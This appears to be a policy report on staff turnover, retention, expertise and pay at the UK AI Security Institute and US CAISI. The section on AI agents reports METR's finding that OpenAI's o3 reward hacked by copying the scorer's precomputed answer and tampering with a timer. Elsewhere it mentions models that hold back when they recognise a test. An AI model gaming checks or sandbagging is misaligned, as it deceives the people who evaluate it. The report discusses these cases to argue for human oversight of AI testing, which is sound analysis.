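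When the aim is to judge an institute's own capability, anyone who stops working there counts as a leaver, wherever they go next. It then helps to group leavers by why they left and where they went.

### How much one year can prove

Suppose 15 of an institute's 100 technical staff leave in a year. That count is exact, but it gives only an uncertain estimate of the underlying rate a forecaster needs, which is a typical employee's chance of leaving in a year. If that chance were 12%, the institute would lose 12 people in an average year but would quite often lose 8 or 16.

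A standard calculation, the 95% confidence interval for a proportion, gives the underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For 15 leavers among 100 people, they run from roughly 9% to 23%. The range widens quickly as the group shrinks:

| Leavers | Staff | Observed rate | Compatible underlying rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100 | 15% | 9% to 23% |
| 6 | 40 | 15% | 7% to 29% |
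| 2 | 10 | 20% | 6% to 51% |

The second row represents a group about the size of CAISI. The third could represent a team of senior specialists. Two resignations might seriously disrupt that team's work, but an outsider could infer almost nothing from them about whether the team has a lasting problem.

Comparing years is just as difficult. If an institute of 100 lost 15 people last year and 22 this year, departures rose by almost half, but chance alone could easily produce that difference. This year's departures would have to reach about 27 before chance became an unlikely explanation by the usual statistical standard.

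Still, small numbers can support some conclusions. A loss of 15 in 100 would be clearly higher than the civil service's 6.9%, which lies below the whole range of compatible rates. The comparison would be fair only if the 15 had left government altogether. Combining years narrows the range, to about 11% to 19% for 45 leavers over three years from a steady staff of 100. But a three-year average hides sudden changes, such as a wave of resignations after a reorganisation.

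All these ranges assume that people decide independently whether to leave, but in a small institute they often don't. A lab may recruit a team leader who brings three colleagues along, or one unpopular decision may drive out several people at once. The uncertainty is therefore greater than the table shows.

### Expertise that ages without anyone leaving

None of these measures shows whether the people who stay still know what they need to know. An equation that economists use for machinery can help here. A factory's stock of machines next year equals this year's stock, minus wear, plus purchases, minus sales. For an institute:

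next year's expertise = (1 − depreciation) × this year's expertise + hiring + training − departures

Depreciation is the share of existing expertise that goes out of date in a year. One can measure the equation's other terms in fully competent, up-to-date testers, so a new recruit might count as 0.7 until they learn the institute's methods. The equation counts people who leave at their end-of-year value, because otherwise it would subtract the outdated part of their knowledge twice.

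The following numbers are all invented. An institute begins with 100 units of expertise. Each year, 20% of its expertise goes out of date, hiring adds 20 units, training adds 10 and departures remove 15. After one year it has 0.8 × 100 + 20 + 10 − 15 = 95 units. The table continues the calculation and adds two other cases.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, training and departures | 100 | 95 | 91 | 88 |
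| Hiring and training, no departures | 100 | 110 | 118 | 124 |
| No hiring, training or departures | 100 | 80 | 64 | 51 |

In the last case, the institute has lost almost half its expertise even though it has no turnover, perfect cohort retention, and an average tenure that rises by a year every year. Such a decline comes partly from new models, which make old tests and tricks less useful. Researchers who came from a lab also gradually lose touch with its unpublished methods, and the best testers often become managers and stop running tests.

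Because expertise depreciates, an institute can respond to departures by keeping its remaining staff current as well as by persuading people to stay. Starting from 100 units, reducing departures from 15 to 10 adds 5 units in the first year, as does reducing depreciation from 20% to 15%. If time for research and visits to other organisations could reduce depreciation by that much, they would be worth as much as persuading a third of the leavers to stay. AISI gives staff an annual stipend and five days off a year for learning and development. Five days are about 2% of a working year, so most of the updating presumably has to happen through the work itself.

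The equation is useful for thinking about the problem, but it is less precise than it looks, partly because skills lose value at different rates. Suppose half of an institute's expertise loses 50% of its value each year (tricks for breaking one family of models, say) and the other half loses 5% (how to design an experiment). The combined loss in the first year is 27.5%. Applying that rate for three years would leave 38 of the original 100 units, but the correct figure is 49, because durable skills make up a growing share of what remains. Payroll records also do not contain a depreciation rate. An institute could estimate one by giving its testers an unfamiliar model with planted faults every year and recording how many they found, provided that the exercise kept pace with current models.

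### What happens when managers have a target

A measure that works when nobody has a reason to manipulate it may stop working once managers' budgets or promotions depend on it.

The simplest way to meet a retention target is to keep people who are not good at the job. Suppose an institute of 100 has ten weak testers who contribute 0.2 units of expertise each, and five other people leave that year. Replacing the ten with people who contribute 0.8 units each would raise the institute's expertise by 6 units. It would also raise turnover from 5% to 15%, so a manager with a turnover target would keep the weak testers.

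British departments may already be slow to dismiss people. In *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, a written answer to MPs, the minister Ian Murray (2025) said that DSIT dismissed two people for failing probation from 2023 to 2025. The department may recruit carefully, or managers may have let weak recruits pass or encouraged them to resign. The figure does not show which explanation is right, but it is no evidence of excessive dismissals that a retention target would correct.

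A seniority target encourages promotions. If an institute moved 20 people from Level 4 to Level 5, the senior share in the earlier example would rise from 50% to 70% without any increase in expertise. Such promotions are not always dishonest. Where pay depends on grade, a promotion may be the only way to respond to an outside offer, so grade inflation can be a side effect of successful retention. AISI's allowances reduce that pressure by letting it pay people more without raising their base salary.

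British statistics list a secondment outside the civil service as a reason for leaving, so a tester who spends a year at a university and returns with better methods counts as a leaver. A manager with a turnover target therefore has a reason to refuse such secondments, even though they are one of the better ways to slow the depreciation of expertise. The same manager could freely approve loans to other departments, because these do not count as departures from the civil service.

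Civil service statistics exclude contractors and agency workers, so an institute could also meet a target by putting everyone it expected to leave soon on contractor terms and reporting a very low turnover rate. Average tenure is even easier to manipulate, because an institute can raise it by not hiring. Institute A would have reported 2.0 years if it had not hired its 60 recruits. If a target depended only on two-year cohort retention, an institute could meet it by paying a bonus at 24 months, even if people resigned a month later.

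Publishing the figures together makes manipulation easier to notice. A hiring freeze raises average tenure but also reduces the number of joiners, and a shift to contractors is visible if the institute has to count them. Using the figures to prompt questions, and not to set managers' pay, would be safer still.

### The least an institute could publish

Both governments already collect much of the necessary information, but they publish it in very different forms, and neither publishes enough to calculate these measures for its AI institute.

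| | UK civil service | US federal government |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Yearly, for 31 March | Monthly |
| Form | Tables of totals | One record per employee or personnel action, without names |
| Smallest unit | Department or organisation | Subagency |
| Protection | Hides counts of 1 to 4 and rounds to the nearest 5 | Removes personal identifiers and redacts some sensitive records |

The American data are more open. OPM's *Data Downloads* (2026) provides separate files for current employees, people who joined and people who left, and the September files were published on 4 November. OPM's *Release Notes* (2026) lists missing records and later corrections, and says that since July anyone has been able to retrieve the files automatically without registering. But the files give no breakdown below what OPM calls the subagency, and CAISI is a small part of one, NIST. The American Institute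 of Physics (AIP) used OPM's data to report that NIST's staff had shrunk by 17% since January 2025, but the data cannot show how many of the lost staff worked on AI testing.

Some figures exist for smaller units. CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026) reported that a single NIST laboratory lost 89 jobs. OPM's *Public Data Release Policy* (2024) generally allows the release of a federal employee's name, job title, grade and salary, with exceptions for sensitive agencies and occupations, so privacy law is not the main obstacle to publishing such figures.

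In Britain, the government publishes leavers by organisation and responsibility level every year, according to *Cabinet Office*, a written answer by the Cabinet Office minister Anna Turley (2025). An institute inside a department is counted only in the department's total. Asking a minister for more detail may not help. In Murray's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025), the reply to a request for staff numbers by grade gave only a total for the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, about 32.9 full-time equivalents. DSIT had since disbanded the unit and spread its functions among other teams, so nobody could continue the series.

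A useful release for an AI institute could be very short. Once a year, for technical staff only, it would give:

- headcount at the start and end of the year, in two or three bands of seniority, with secondees and contractors listed separately
- the number of people who joined and the number who left
- leavers over the past three years, divided into those who resigned from government, moved elsewhere in government, finished a fixed term or secondment, or left for another reason
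- for each year's intake, the number hired and the number still there after one, two and three years
- the number with recent experience of building or testing models at a frontier lab

An outsider could use these figures to calculate the turnover rate, cohort retention, a yearly survival curve and two measures of seniority, while average tenure would add little.

The institute should publish each line separately, because dividing 15 leavers by three bands and four reasons would produce 12 cells averaging just over one person each, and British rules would hide almost all of them. Even when lines are separate, a reader can find a missing part by subtraction if the table gives the total and all the other parts, so it is safer to merge small categories until each has at least five people. CAISI might have to use only two bands.

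Rounding the number of leavers adds little to the uncertainty in turnover rates. A published figure of 15 could mean anything from 13 to 17 leavers, or a rate of 13% to 17% in an institute of 100. Chance already makes the underlying rate far more uncertain than that.

Publishing staffing figures raises a reasonable security objection, since a foreign intelligence service would like to know if a testing team had collapsed. But totals for the whole institute, published some months late, would reveal little about any one team. The British government has already published staff data for a single profession in *Civil Service internal transfers within the Policy profession* (2026), which covers ten years of moves.

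The categories then have to stay the same. In 2025 OPM moved dismissals for misconduct or poor performance into "other separations", alongside deaths, as the Partnership for Public Service's *Latest FedScope data offers a glimpse into federal workforce changes under DOGE* (2025) noted. A similar change at an institute could hide a rise in dismissals. The institute should also keep one data series if its name or department changes, and count people as leavers only when they stop doing its work.

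## What staff turnover does to performance and institutional memory

The AI institutes have so little history that the best evidence on the effects of departures comes from older public bodies, chiefly schools and procurement offices, where results are easier to count. Economists have found that competent staff make a large difference and that sudden turnover can do harm. It is less clear how much harm a single departure does, since that depends on who leaves and who takes over.

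### Schools after a change of mayor

Comparing organisations with high and low turnover can mislead, because bad management may cause both resignations and poor results. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) avoids most of this problem by comparing Brazilian towns where the ruling party barely lost the mayoral elections of 2008 and 2012 with towns where it barely won. The outcome of such close elections is close to random. Municipal governments in Brazil run about two-thirds of primary schools and appoint many of the headmasters, so a new ruling party often brings new school staff.

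In a 2018 version of the study, Akhtari and colleagues reported that a change of party raised the share of headmasters replaced within a year by 28 percentage points and the share of teachers by 11 points. Test scores were 0.08 standard deviations lower for fourth-graders and 0.05 lower for eighth-graders. A fall of 0.08 would move a pupil from the middle of the distribution to about the 47th percentile. That is small for one child, but roughly a third of the effect of some of the most successful education reforms. The effect lasted up to three years.

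The staff changes are the most likely cause of the drop in test scores. Each town also had schools the mayor did not control, and in those schools neither staff replacement nor test scores changed, so a local recession or crime wave is an unlikely explanation. Municipal spending did not fall, and scores dropped whether the new party was on the left or the right. Gallegos (2023), in *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, reproduced the main results with only minor differences in computation.

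The new headmasters had less experience and the new teachers less education, but these differences accounted for only part of the fall in scores. Staff in these schools also reported less training and collaboration with colleagues. A school may therefore perform worse even when it replaces a teacher with an equally good one, because the newcomer has not yet learned to work with the other staff.

Brazil's mayors replaced many people at once, probably in some cases to reward supporters. An AI institute that loses a few people at a time and hires on merit should suffer less. It would also be wrong to calculate the harm per departure from these figures, since a change of party may disrupt schools in other ways. The study is most relevant to sudden political upheaval, such as a reorganisation that drives out many of an institute's staff in a few months.

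### How much individual officials matter

*Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness* (Best, Hjort and Szakonyi, 2023) uses data on 16 million public purchases in Russia to measure what individual officials contribute. A Russian school or hospital buys its supplies through a procurement officer. Many officers worked for several organisations, and many organisations used several officers, so the economists could see how prices changed when the same hospital changed officer. To compare similar purchases, they used software to sort them into narrow categories based on the text of the contracts.

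In Russian public procurement, the prices an organisation paid fell sharply when it switched to a more effective officer and rose when it switched to a less effective one. Officers and organisations together accounted for 39% of the variation in prices, in roughly equal parts. If the worst quarter of buyers had performed as well as those at the 75th percentile, Russia would have saved about 12% of its spending, or $10 billion a year.

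This is strong evidence that individuals matter, even in a job with detailed rules. But it is evidence about differences between officers, and it shows little about the effect of turnover itself, because prices would stay about the same if an equally effective officer replaced one who left. About half of the explained variation was also attributable to the organisation, which keeps that part of its performance when an officer leaves.

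Best and colleagues also found that a good rule can partly make up for weak staff. Russia sometimes paid suppliers of foreign-made goods only 85% of their bid, to favour domestic manufacturers. The policy lowered prices by 12% when the least effective quarter of officials applied it, but by only 0.7% when the most effective quarter did. This approach suits buying standard goods because the government knows in advance what a good purchase looks like. Such a rule is harder to write for testing an AI model with unfamiliar abilities.

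American evidence comes from federal contracts for services and construction. A simple comparison of offices could mislead here too, since a competent office may attract harder contracts. *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses the deaths of certain employees. A death can lower an office's competence for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of its contracts, so any later change in results probably comes from the lost competence. The paper finds that greater competence reduced delays, cost overruns and renegotiations.

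In an earlier version under the same title, Decarolis and Iossa (2018) estimated what would have happened if every federal bureau had been as competent as NASA, which ranked in about the top tenth. Between 2010 and 2015, contracts would have run 7.2 million fewer days late in total, and price renegotiations would have fallen by $13.5 billion. These figures are rough because they are extrapolated from the effect of a few deaths to a change across the whole government. Both versions identified cooperation within the office as a key reason for the results, which fits the findings from Brazil.

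An ordinary resignation should do less damage than a death, which leaves no time for a handover. An institute whose testers give three months' notice can ask them to explain unfinished work and introduce their successors to contacts at the labs. But resignations, unlike deaths, may disproportionately remove the people with the best outside offers.

### The cost of churn in Whitehall

British evidence is closer to AISI's circumstances but weaker on cause and effect. The Institute for Government's *Moving on* (January 2019) estimated that excessive turnover cost the civil service up to £74 million a year in recruitment, training and lost productivity. That was only about £170 for each of the roughly 430,000 people the civil service then employed.

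The think tank considered the indirect costs higher, but gave examples rather than a total. One was Universal Credit, a reform that merged several welfare payments into one, where changes of leadership had contributed to the troubles. Sasse (2019) wrote in *First degree churn*, his summary of the research, that the Treasury's welfare spending team turned over almost entirely in under three years. A team like that may still have all its files, but nobody who remembers why ministers rejected an earlier version of a policy. These cases show how turnover can do harm, but not how much better the projects would have gone with stable teams.

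AISI has since moved into a department with a poor record on this measure. One in four staff left the Cabinet Office in 2017–18, according to *Cabinet Office and MHCLG top staff turnover league table* (Johnstone, 2019), although only about 9% of officials across government left the civil service itself. The Cabinet Office figure is old and covers mostly non-technical staff, and some of those who left had probably been on temporary loan. It is therefore a poor basis for estimating AISI's own turnover rate, but it is a reason to publish that rate.

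Turnover improved little the following year, and the Institute for Government's *Whitehall Monitor 2020* reported that it had risen at five departments. The share of officials leaving the civil service has since fallen to 6.9%, but without figures for moves within departments, it is impossible to tell whether the kind of churn that worried the institute has also fallen.

### When turnover helps

Meier and Hicklin (2008), in *Employee turnover and organizational performance*, questioned the assumption that turnover always harms public bodies. They followed several hundred Texas school districts over nine years. Higher teacher turnover was associated with worse results on the state's basic skills exam, the districts' main goal. But on a harder goal, preparing pupils to do well in college entrance exams, results were best when turnover was moderate. They argued that new staff bring ideas, which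 help most when a task is difficult and routine methods do not work.

AI testing looks more like the harder goal. A recruit who has just spent two years at a frontier lab may know of methods that nobody at the institute has tried. Still, the Texas study compared districts and had nothing like a close election to separate cause from coincidence. A turnover rate that is moderate for teachers also isn't necessarily moderate for AI researchers.

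Whether replacing a staff member increases an institute's expertise depends on how long the newcomer stays. Suppose a tester with dated skills contributes 0.8 units of expertise a year. The tester resigns, the post stays empty for four months, and the successor then takes six months to reach a full rate of 1.0 units a year, averaging half that rate on the way. In the first twelve months after the resignation, the institute gets about 0.42 units from the post instead of 0.80. It gains 0.2 units in each later year, so it takes almost three years from the resignation to make up the 0.38 units lost. If successors typically leave after two years, the institute never makes up the loss, even though every recruit is better than the person they replaced.

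Why people leave also matters. *Employee Voluntary and Involuntary Turnover and Organizational Performance*, a later article that used four years of data from Florida school districts, started from the theory that resignations steadily lower performance, whereas dismissals improve it up to a point. An institute chooses whom to dismiss but not who resigns, so a combined figure can hide opposite effects. This is one more reason to publish the number of leavers by reason for leaving.

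Research on companies suggests that turnover has a small average effect on performance. *Meta-Analytic Review of Employee Turnover as a Predictor of Firm Performance* combined 48 samples and found a correlation of −0.03 between the two, although the relationship was stronger in some settings. Most of those organisations did not depend on a few dozen specialists in a new field, so the average may understate the risk for an AI institute. The finding is still a reason not to treat every rise in turnover as a sign of decline.

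### How organisations forget

Economists use the term organisational forgetting for a group's loss of skill it had gained through practice. C. Lanier Benkard measured it in *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), a study of how Lockheed built the L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner. Aircraft makers usually need fewer hours of labour per plane as they build more of them. Lockheed's hours fell at first, but when production slowed in the 1970s and later recovered, the company needed more labour per plane than before, which suggests it had lost some of the experience it had gained.

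Benkard therefore let old experience fade in his model:

this month's experience = δ × last month's experience + planes built last month

Here δ is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. Benkard estimated it at about 0.96, a loss of 4% a month. Over twelve months, this compounds to about 0.61, so Lockheed lost around 39% of its experience each year unless it built more planes to replace it.

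A factory that loses 39% of its experience by stopping for a year loses a smaller share of its productivity. If labour per plane falls by 20% whenever experience doubles, a traditional rule of thumb in aircraft manufacturing, the factory would need about 17% more labour for its next plane.

Lockheed also introduced a new version of the plane during the same period, and part of the extra labour went into learning to build it. Benkard allowed for this by estimating how much experience with one version carried over to the other, and found that only some did. Both results are relevant to AI testing, where a team may lose its skill with old models and find that what remains only partly applies to new ones.

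It's less certain that departures cause the forgetting. People also get worse at tasks they rarely perform, and a factory that lays off workers may move the remaining ones to unfamiliar jobs. In a 1990 study of shipyards that built Liberty ships, the American cargo vessels of the Second World War, Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple found that the yards quickly lost the productivity they had gained from experience, but that hiring and firing did not contribute significantly to changes in productivity. This is possibly because the yards had divided the work into simple, standard tasks, which made workers easy to replace. Members of a small team of AI testers are much harder to replace.

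Using Benkard's 39% as the depreciation rate in the previous section's equation for an institute's expertise, without adjustment, would count some departures twice. The 39% includes experience lost for any reason, and the equation already subtracts departures separately.

His model suggests that an institute can lose expertise while keeping all its staff. Suppose an institute runs four major evaluations a month and its experience fades at Lockheed's rate. Its stock of experience settles at 100 evaluations, where the 4% lost each month equals the four added. If labs then share fewer models and the institute can run only two evaluations a month, its stock falls to about 81 after a year and eventually to 50. Nobody at AISI has estimated such a rate, and testers can practise on open-weight models. But lost access, which the second section treated as separate from expertise, would gradually reduce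 expertise as well.

### What Inspect can store

An institute can guard against losing knowledge when staff leave by turning what they know into software and records. AISI's best example is Inspect, which it released as open-source software in 2024. A test in Inspect has three main parts: a set of tasks, a procedure that sets how the model attempts them and which tools it may use, and a rule for scoring the answers. As the test runs, Inspect records the model's messages, actions and scores in a log that a tester can open later.

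With saved tests and logs, someone who joins AISI after the designer of a hacking test has left can run the same test on a new model, using the same tools and scoring rule, and compare the results with old ones. They can also read the logs to see how earlier models failed. Without these records, they might have to rebuild the test from a few paragraphs in a published report, and could not be sure whether a change in the score came from the model or from the rebuilt test.

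Publishing the software adds another safeguard, because other people would still understand the code if AISI's own engineers resigned. Researchers at companies, universities and other governments use Inspect, so AISI can hire people who already know it. Outsiders also find faults and contribute tests, and another organisation, Meridian Labs, helps develop the software.

Much of a tester's judgement stays outside the software:

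| Part of a test | What Inspect keeps | What a new tester must work out |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The exact problems | Whether they still reveal anything about current models |
| Procedure | Instructions, tools and limits | Whether a better set-up would show more ability |
| Scoring | The rule for marking answers | Whether a high score came from a shortcut |
| Log | What the model did | Which of thousands of runs to read, and what they mean |

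Suppose a new model solves 12% of a set of hacking tasks, where its predecessor solved 30%, and the logs show that it usually stopped early. It may be worse at hacking, or its safeguards may have made it stop. Perhaps it used up the test's computing budget, or recognised that it was in a test and held back. Each explanation calls for a different follow-up. The tester could ask the lab for a version without safeguards, raise the budget, or make the simulated network more realistic. Inspect can run all of these tests, but somebody has to think of them first.

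Knowledge of what to test is even harder to store, because the software contains only the tests that somebody decided to build. If nobody at an institute suspects that models could sabotage the research they assist with, newcomers won't learn from the files to check for it. The code also rarely records why earlier staff abandoned other designs, so a successor may spend weeks on an idea that their predecessors already knew would fail.

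Better records would narrow this gap. Testers could write a page on each design they rejected and keep a collection of misleading results, each with the correct explanation, so that new recruits could practise on real mistakes. Writing these notes would take time from the institute's busiest people, who are also the most likely to receive offers from labs, so managers would have to ask for them well before anyone resigned. The notes would also become less useful as newer models replaced the ones they described.

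### NIST after the 2025 departures

NIST's workforce has shrunk by 17% since January 2025. Its Information Technology Laboratory, which does much of the agency's cybersecurity work, lost 89 jobs. Nobody has published an equivalent figure for NIST's AI specialists.

Eric Geller reported for Cybersecurity Dive, in *NIST loses key cyber experts in standards and research* (2025), that Matthew Scholl, the head of NIST's Computer Security Division, had accepted the Trump administration's offer to leave, as had roughly a dozen of his subordinates, including the leaders of some of the division's research and testing groups. Early retirement offers appeal most to people with long service, so an agency that uses them to cut staff can lose a larger share of its experience than of its headcount.

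There is some evidence that the cuts have damaged NIST's work. CyberScoop reported that NIST officials said the cuts had affected encryption, among other priorities. Federal agencies must use encryption products that meet NIST's standards, and a shortage of reviewers can delay the approval of new ones. The officials were well placed to know, but managers who have lost staff also have a reason to emphasise the consequences.

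Other problems at NIST began before the cuts. The agency runs the National Vulnerability Database, which adds severity ratings and other details to public reports of software flaws. NIST fell badly behind on this work in February 2024, almost a year before the departures began, while the number of reported flaws kept growing. Losing staff may have made the backlog harder to clear.

The evidence for AI testing is more mixed. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, despite the staff losses at its parent agency and several changes of director. It may have kept the people it most needed, or drawn on work that others had begun. The number of evaluations doesn't measure their quality, so either a healthy centre or one whose remaining staff were running old tests on new models could have reached that total.

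### AI agents as substitutes for staff

If AI agents can write code, run experiments and analyse the results, a government may need far fewer experts. This objection is serious because research engineering takes up much of the time in building a test. AI companies already use their own systems to develop the next ones, and an institute should be able to use similar tools to test them.

Suppose a test takes ten days of skilled work, seven on engineering and three on choosing the tasks and interpreting the results. If AI agents cut the engineering by 90%, the test takes 3.7 days, so an institute that needed 20 testers could do the same work with seven or eight. Agents might also reduce the knowledge lost when staff leave, because an agent that could search every log and design note would answer many of the questions that newcomers now have to ask colleagues.

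But choosing and interpreting would then make up 81% of the human work, up from 30%. Each departure would also matter more, because one person is 5% of a team of 20 but 14% of a team of seven. By making engineering easier, agents are also likely to increase the number of tests, and five times as many tests would produce five times as many results to interpret. So agents would reduce the number of engineers an institute needs for a given amount of work, but make it more dependent on the experts who remain.

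Agents may take over interpretation too. De Zoete and Burnikell remarked that self-improvement without human involvement had come closer. This implies that companies still needed people for part of the work in 2026, but not that they will keep needing people for as much of it. A better reply to the objection is that a government must be able to check the agents it relies on.

Agents can score well for the wrong reasons. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by Sydney Von Arx, Lawrence Chan and Elizabeth Barnes of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes a run in which OpenAI's o3 had to make a program faster. The model found the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated, returned it as its own, and tampered with the timer so that its program appeared fast. METR detected cheating in about 30% of o3's runs on one set of research tasks, but in fewer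 than 1% on another. It suggested that this was partly because the model could see the scoring code in the first set.

That model is now old, and its successors may cheat more or less often, but the example still shows why checkers have to look beyond the score. Anyone who saw only the score would have thought the model was an excellent programmer. To discover the cheating, they would have had to examine the run or build a monitor that could detect it. An institute that let agents design its tests, run them and write up the results could make the same mistake without anyone noticing.

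Checking a sample of runs reduces the work but does not remove it. If an agent marks 1% of runs wrongly, a person must read about 300 randomly chosen runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. At ten minutes each, that takes 50 hours. The reader must also be able to recognise the error, which requires much of the expertise that the agent was supposed to replace.

Using a second AI model as the checker would save time and would probably work well for many routine errors, but two models may miss the same errors, especially if the same company made both. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that language models acting as judges tended to rate their own writing above other models' writing, even when human readers saw no difference in quality. A government that used a lab's agent to test the same lab's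 new model would need to rule out a similar bias.

An institute would also depend on the lab for access to the agent. A company or its government could restrict a research tool, just as Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI before the model's release. The institute can protect itself by running open-weight agents on its own computers, but these lag some months behind closed models, so it would be examining a stronger model with a somewhat weaker tool. It would still need people who could tell when the tool had missed something.

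## The pay gap between government institutes and AI companies

AI companies want to hire the people best able to check an AI agent's work. In *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, counted AISI's candidates among the most heavily recruited people in their fields. The pay gap is the difference between what an institute and a frontier lab would pay the same person, including pension and equity (shares in the company). Job adverts reveal much of the gap, so outsiders can estimate it more easily than turnover or tenure.

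### What AISI offers

In August 2026 the AI Security Institute advertised technical posts at five levels. Each salary combines base pay and a technical allowance, and the employer adds a pension contribution of 28.97% of base pay only.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total salary | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | about £11,500 |
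| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | about £13,700 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | about £17,900 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | about £21,600 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | about £21,600 |

Staff receive the allowance as part of their monthly pay and can spend it as they like, according to the AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. But it doesn't count towards their pension, and at Level 7 it makes up almost half the salary.

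The limit of £145,000 does not apply to the institute's leaders. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute's advert *Chief Research Officer* offered a salary of £230,000 to £240,000 for someone to run the institute jointly with its director. The institute also offered a pension contribution of at least £66,631, calculated on the whole salary.

Some job adverts overstate the pension contribution. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology advertised a technical post at £135,000 with a contribution of £39,109, which is 28.97% of the full salary. If the post had the usual split for Level 6 at the time, the contribution under AISI's rule would have been about £19,900. A candidate could therefore have overvalued the offer by about £19,000 a year.

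### A top salary that has not risen

AISI's top technical salary was already £145,000 in April 2025, when an advert on the job site Jobijoba divided it into £68,770 of base and £76,230 of allowance. The higher base of £74,605 had appeared by May 2026, in the AI Security Institute's *Workstream Lead, Chem-Bio*. At Level 7 the allowance fell by exactly as much as the base rose, so the only gain was in the pension contribution:

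(£74,605 − £68,770) × 28.97% = £5,835 × 0.2897 ≈ £1,690 a year

In February 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* applied a pension rate of 28.97% to the old base salary, and the rate stayed the same after the change. Salary and pension contribution together therefore rose by about 1%, from about £164,900 to £166,600.

The change would cost the employer £1,690 and give the employee a larger pension. Under the main civil service scheme, each year of work earns a pension of 2.32% of that year's pensionable pay, adjusted for inflation, according to the BMA's *Civil service pension scheme*, a guide from the British doctors' union. The higher pensionable pay would therefore add about £135 a year to the pension for every year worked. Employees also contribute 7.35% of pensionable pay at salaries in this range, according to the guide, so a Level 7 researcher would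 pay about £430 more a year before tax relief and take home slightly less.

The employer's pension contribution rate will drop to 22.32% in April 2027, according to the *Civil Service Pension Scheme Great Britain 2024 Actuarial Valuation Results*. AISI's contribution for a Level 7 researcher would then fall by almost £5,000 a year, although the formula for the researcher's pension would stay the same. A measure of the pay gap that counted employer contributions as pay would therefore wrongly show a pay cut.

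Inflation has had a larger effect than the new split. The AI Safety Institute, as it then was, advertised Levels 5 and 6 at £105,000 to £135,000 in the spring of 2024. By 21 June, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Senior Software Engineer (AI Safety Institute)* (2024) listed Levels 3 to 6 at £65,000 to £135,000. The range was the same in the summer of 2026. British consumer prices rose 3.6% in the year to June 2025. Assuming they rose another 3% the following year, the total increase was 6.7%, and £135,000 in 2026 bought what about £126,500 had bought two years earlier. AISI would have had to offer about £144,000 at the top of Level 6 to match inflation.

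Individual researchers may not have become poorer, since they can move up within a level or be promoted. But a recruit in 2026 got a worse offer in real terms than an equally experienced recruit in 2024. The split between base salary and allowance also weakens the effect of ordinary civil service pay rises. The base for Level 3 rose by 11.6%, from £35,720 to £39,850, and AISI cut the allowance by the same £4,130.

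### CAISI's ceiling and other public employers

CAISI's pay follows the rules of its parent, NIST, which uses its own broad pay bands instead of the usual federal grades. Managers can start a recruit anywhere within a band. But salary, including the supplement for expensive cities, generally cannot exceed a legal ceiling, which was $197,200 in 2026. That is about £147,000, almost the same as AISI's top technical salary.

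Federal agencies can pay more by offering a recruitment or retention bonus, normally up to 25% of salary for each year the employee agrees to stay, although total pay for the year generally cannot exceed $253,100. They can also ask OPM to approve salaries above the usual ceiling for a small number of critical posts. "Direct hire" authority, which the government has used for AI specialists, speeds up hiring by letting an agency skip some steps of competitive recruitment, but it does not raise pay.

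CAISI's budget may limit pay more than the law does. Its annual appropriation is $10 million. Salaries alone for forty people would cost $7.9 million at the ceiling and $10.1 million at the higher maximum of $253,100. Authority to pay higher salaries would therefore help only if Congress also provided the money.

AISI pays well by the standards of British public research. In late 2026 the Alan Turing Institute (2026), the national institute for AI and data science, advertised salaries of £46,415 to £52,494 for research associates, £57,000 to £59,000 for senior research associates, and £96,000 to £115,000 for partner and distinguished scientists. AISI's lowest technical salary is higher than the Turing's offer to a senior research associate, and AISI's highest is 26% above the Turing's top advertised rate. The jobs aren't identical, but an AISI researcher who left for more money would be unlikely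 to go to the Turing.

### What the labs offer

In 2025, Anthropic advertised alignment research jobs at about £250,000 to £270,000 in London and $315,000 to $340,000 in San Francisco, before equity. OpenAI advertised pay above $400,000 for safety researchers in San Francisco. Google DeepMind advertised some American research posts at a lower base salary of $166,000 to $244,000, plus a bonus and shares. These figures are a year old and the labs have kept competing for the same people, so the figures are more likely to understate current pay than overstate it.

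Anthropic's San Francisco salary range converts to about £235,000 to £254,000, slightly less than its London range. An AISI researcher could therefore roughly double their salary without leaving London.

A few people can earn far more. A Wall Street Journal report that Mint carried in March 2026 described offers worth hundreds of millions of dollars to the most sought-after researchers. Those offers are a poor guide to the pay gap for a typical AISI tester, but many staff had turned down multimillion-dollar packages, according to a New York Times report in The Indian Express.

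Much of the pay at AI companies is equity, which is hard to value. Suppose a company grants a researcher shares worth $800,000, a quarter of which become theirs each year. At the price on the day of the grant, the shares add $200,000 a year to the salary. They add $400,000 a year if the price then doubles and $100,000 if it halves.

The value of shares to a researcher also depends on whether they can be sold. Google DeepMind's staff receive shares in its parent company, Alphabet, which trade on a stock exchange. Staff at a private company usually have to wait until it lists its shares or arranges a sale, as OpenAI did in October 2025, when current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of stock. A listing or sale makes equity more valuable to a cautious person even if the share price stays the same. In December 2025, according to the Journal's report, OpenAI also abolished the initial waiting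 period before new employees received any of their shares. This made joining less risky for anyone unsure how long they would stay.

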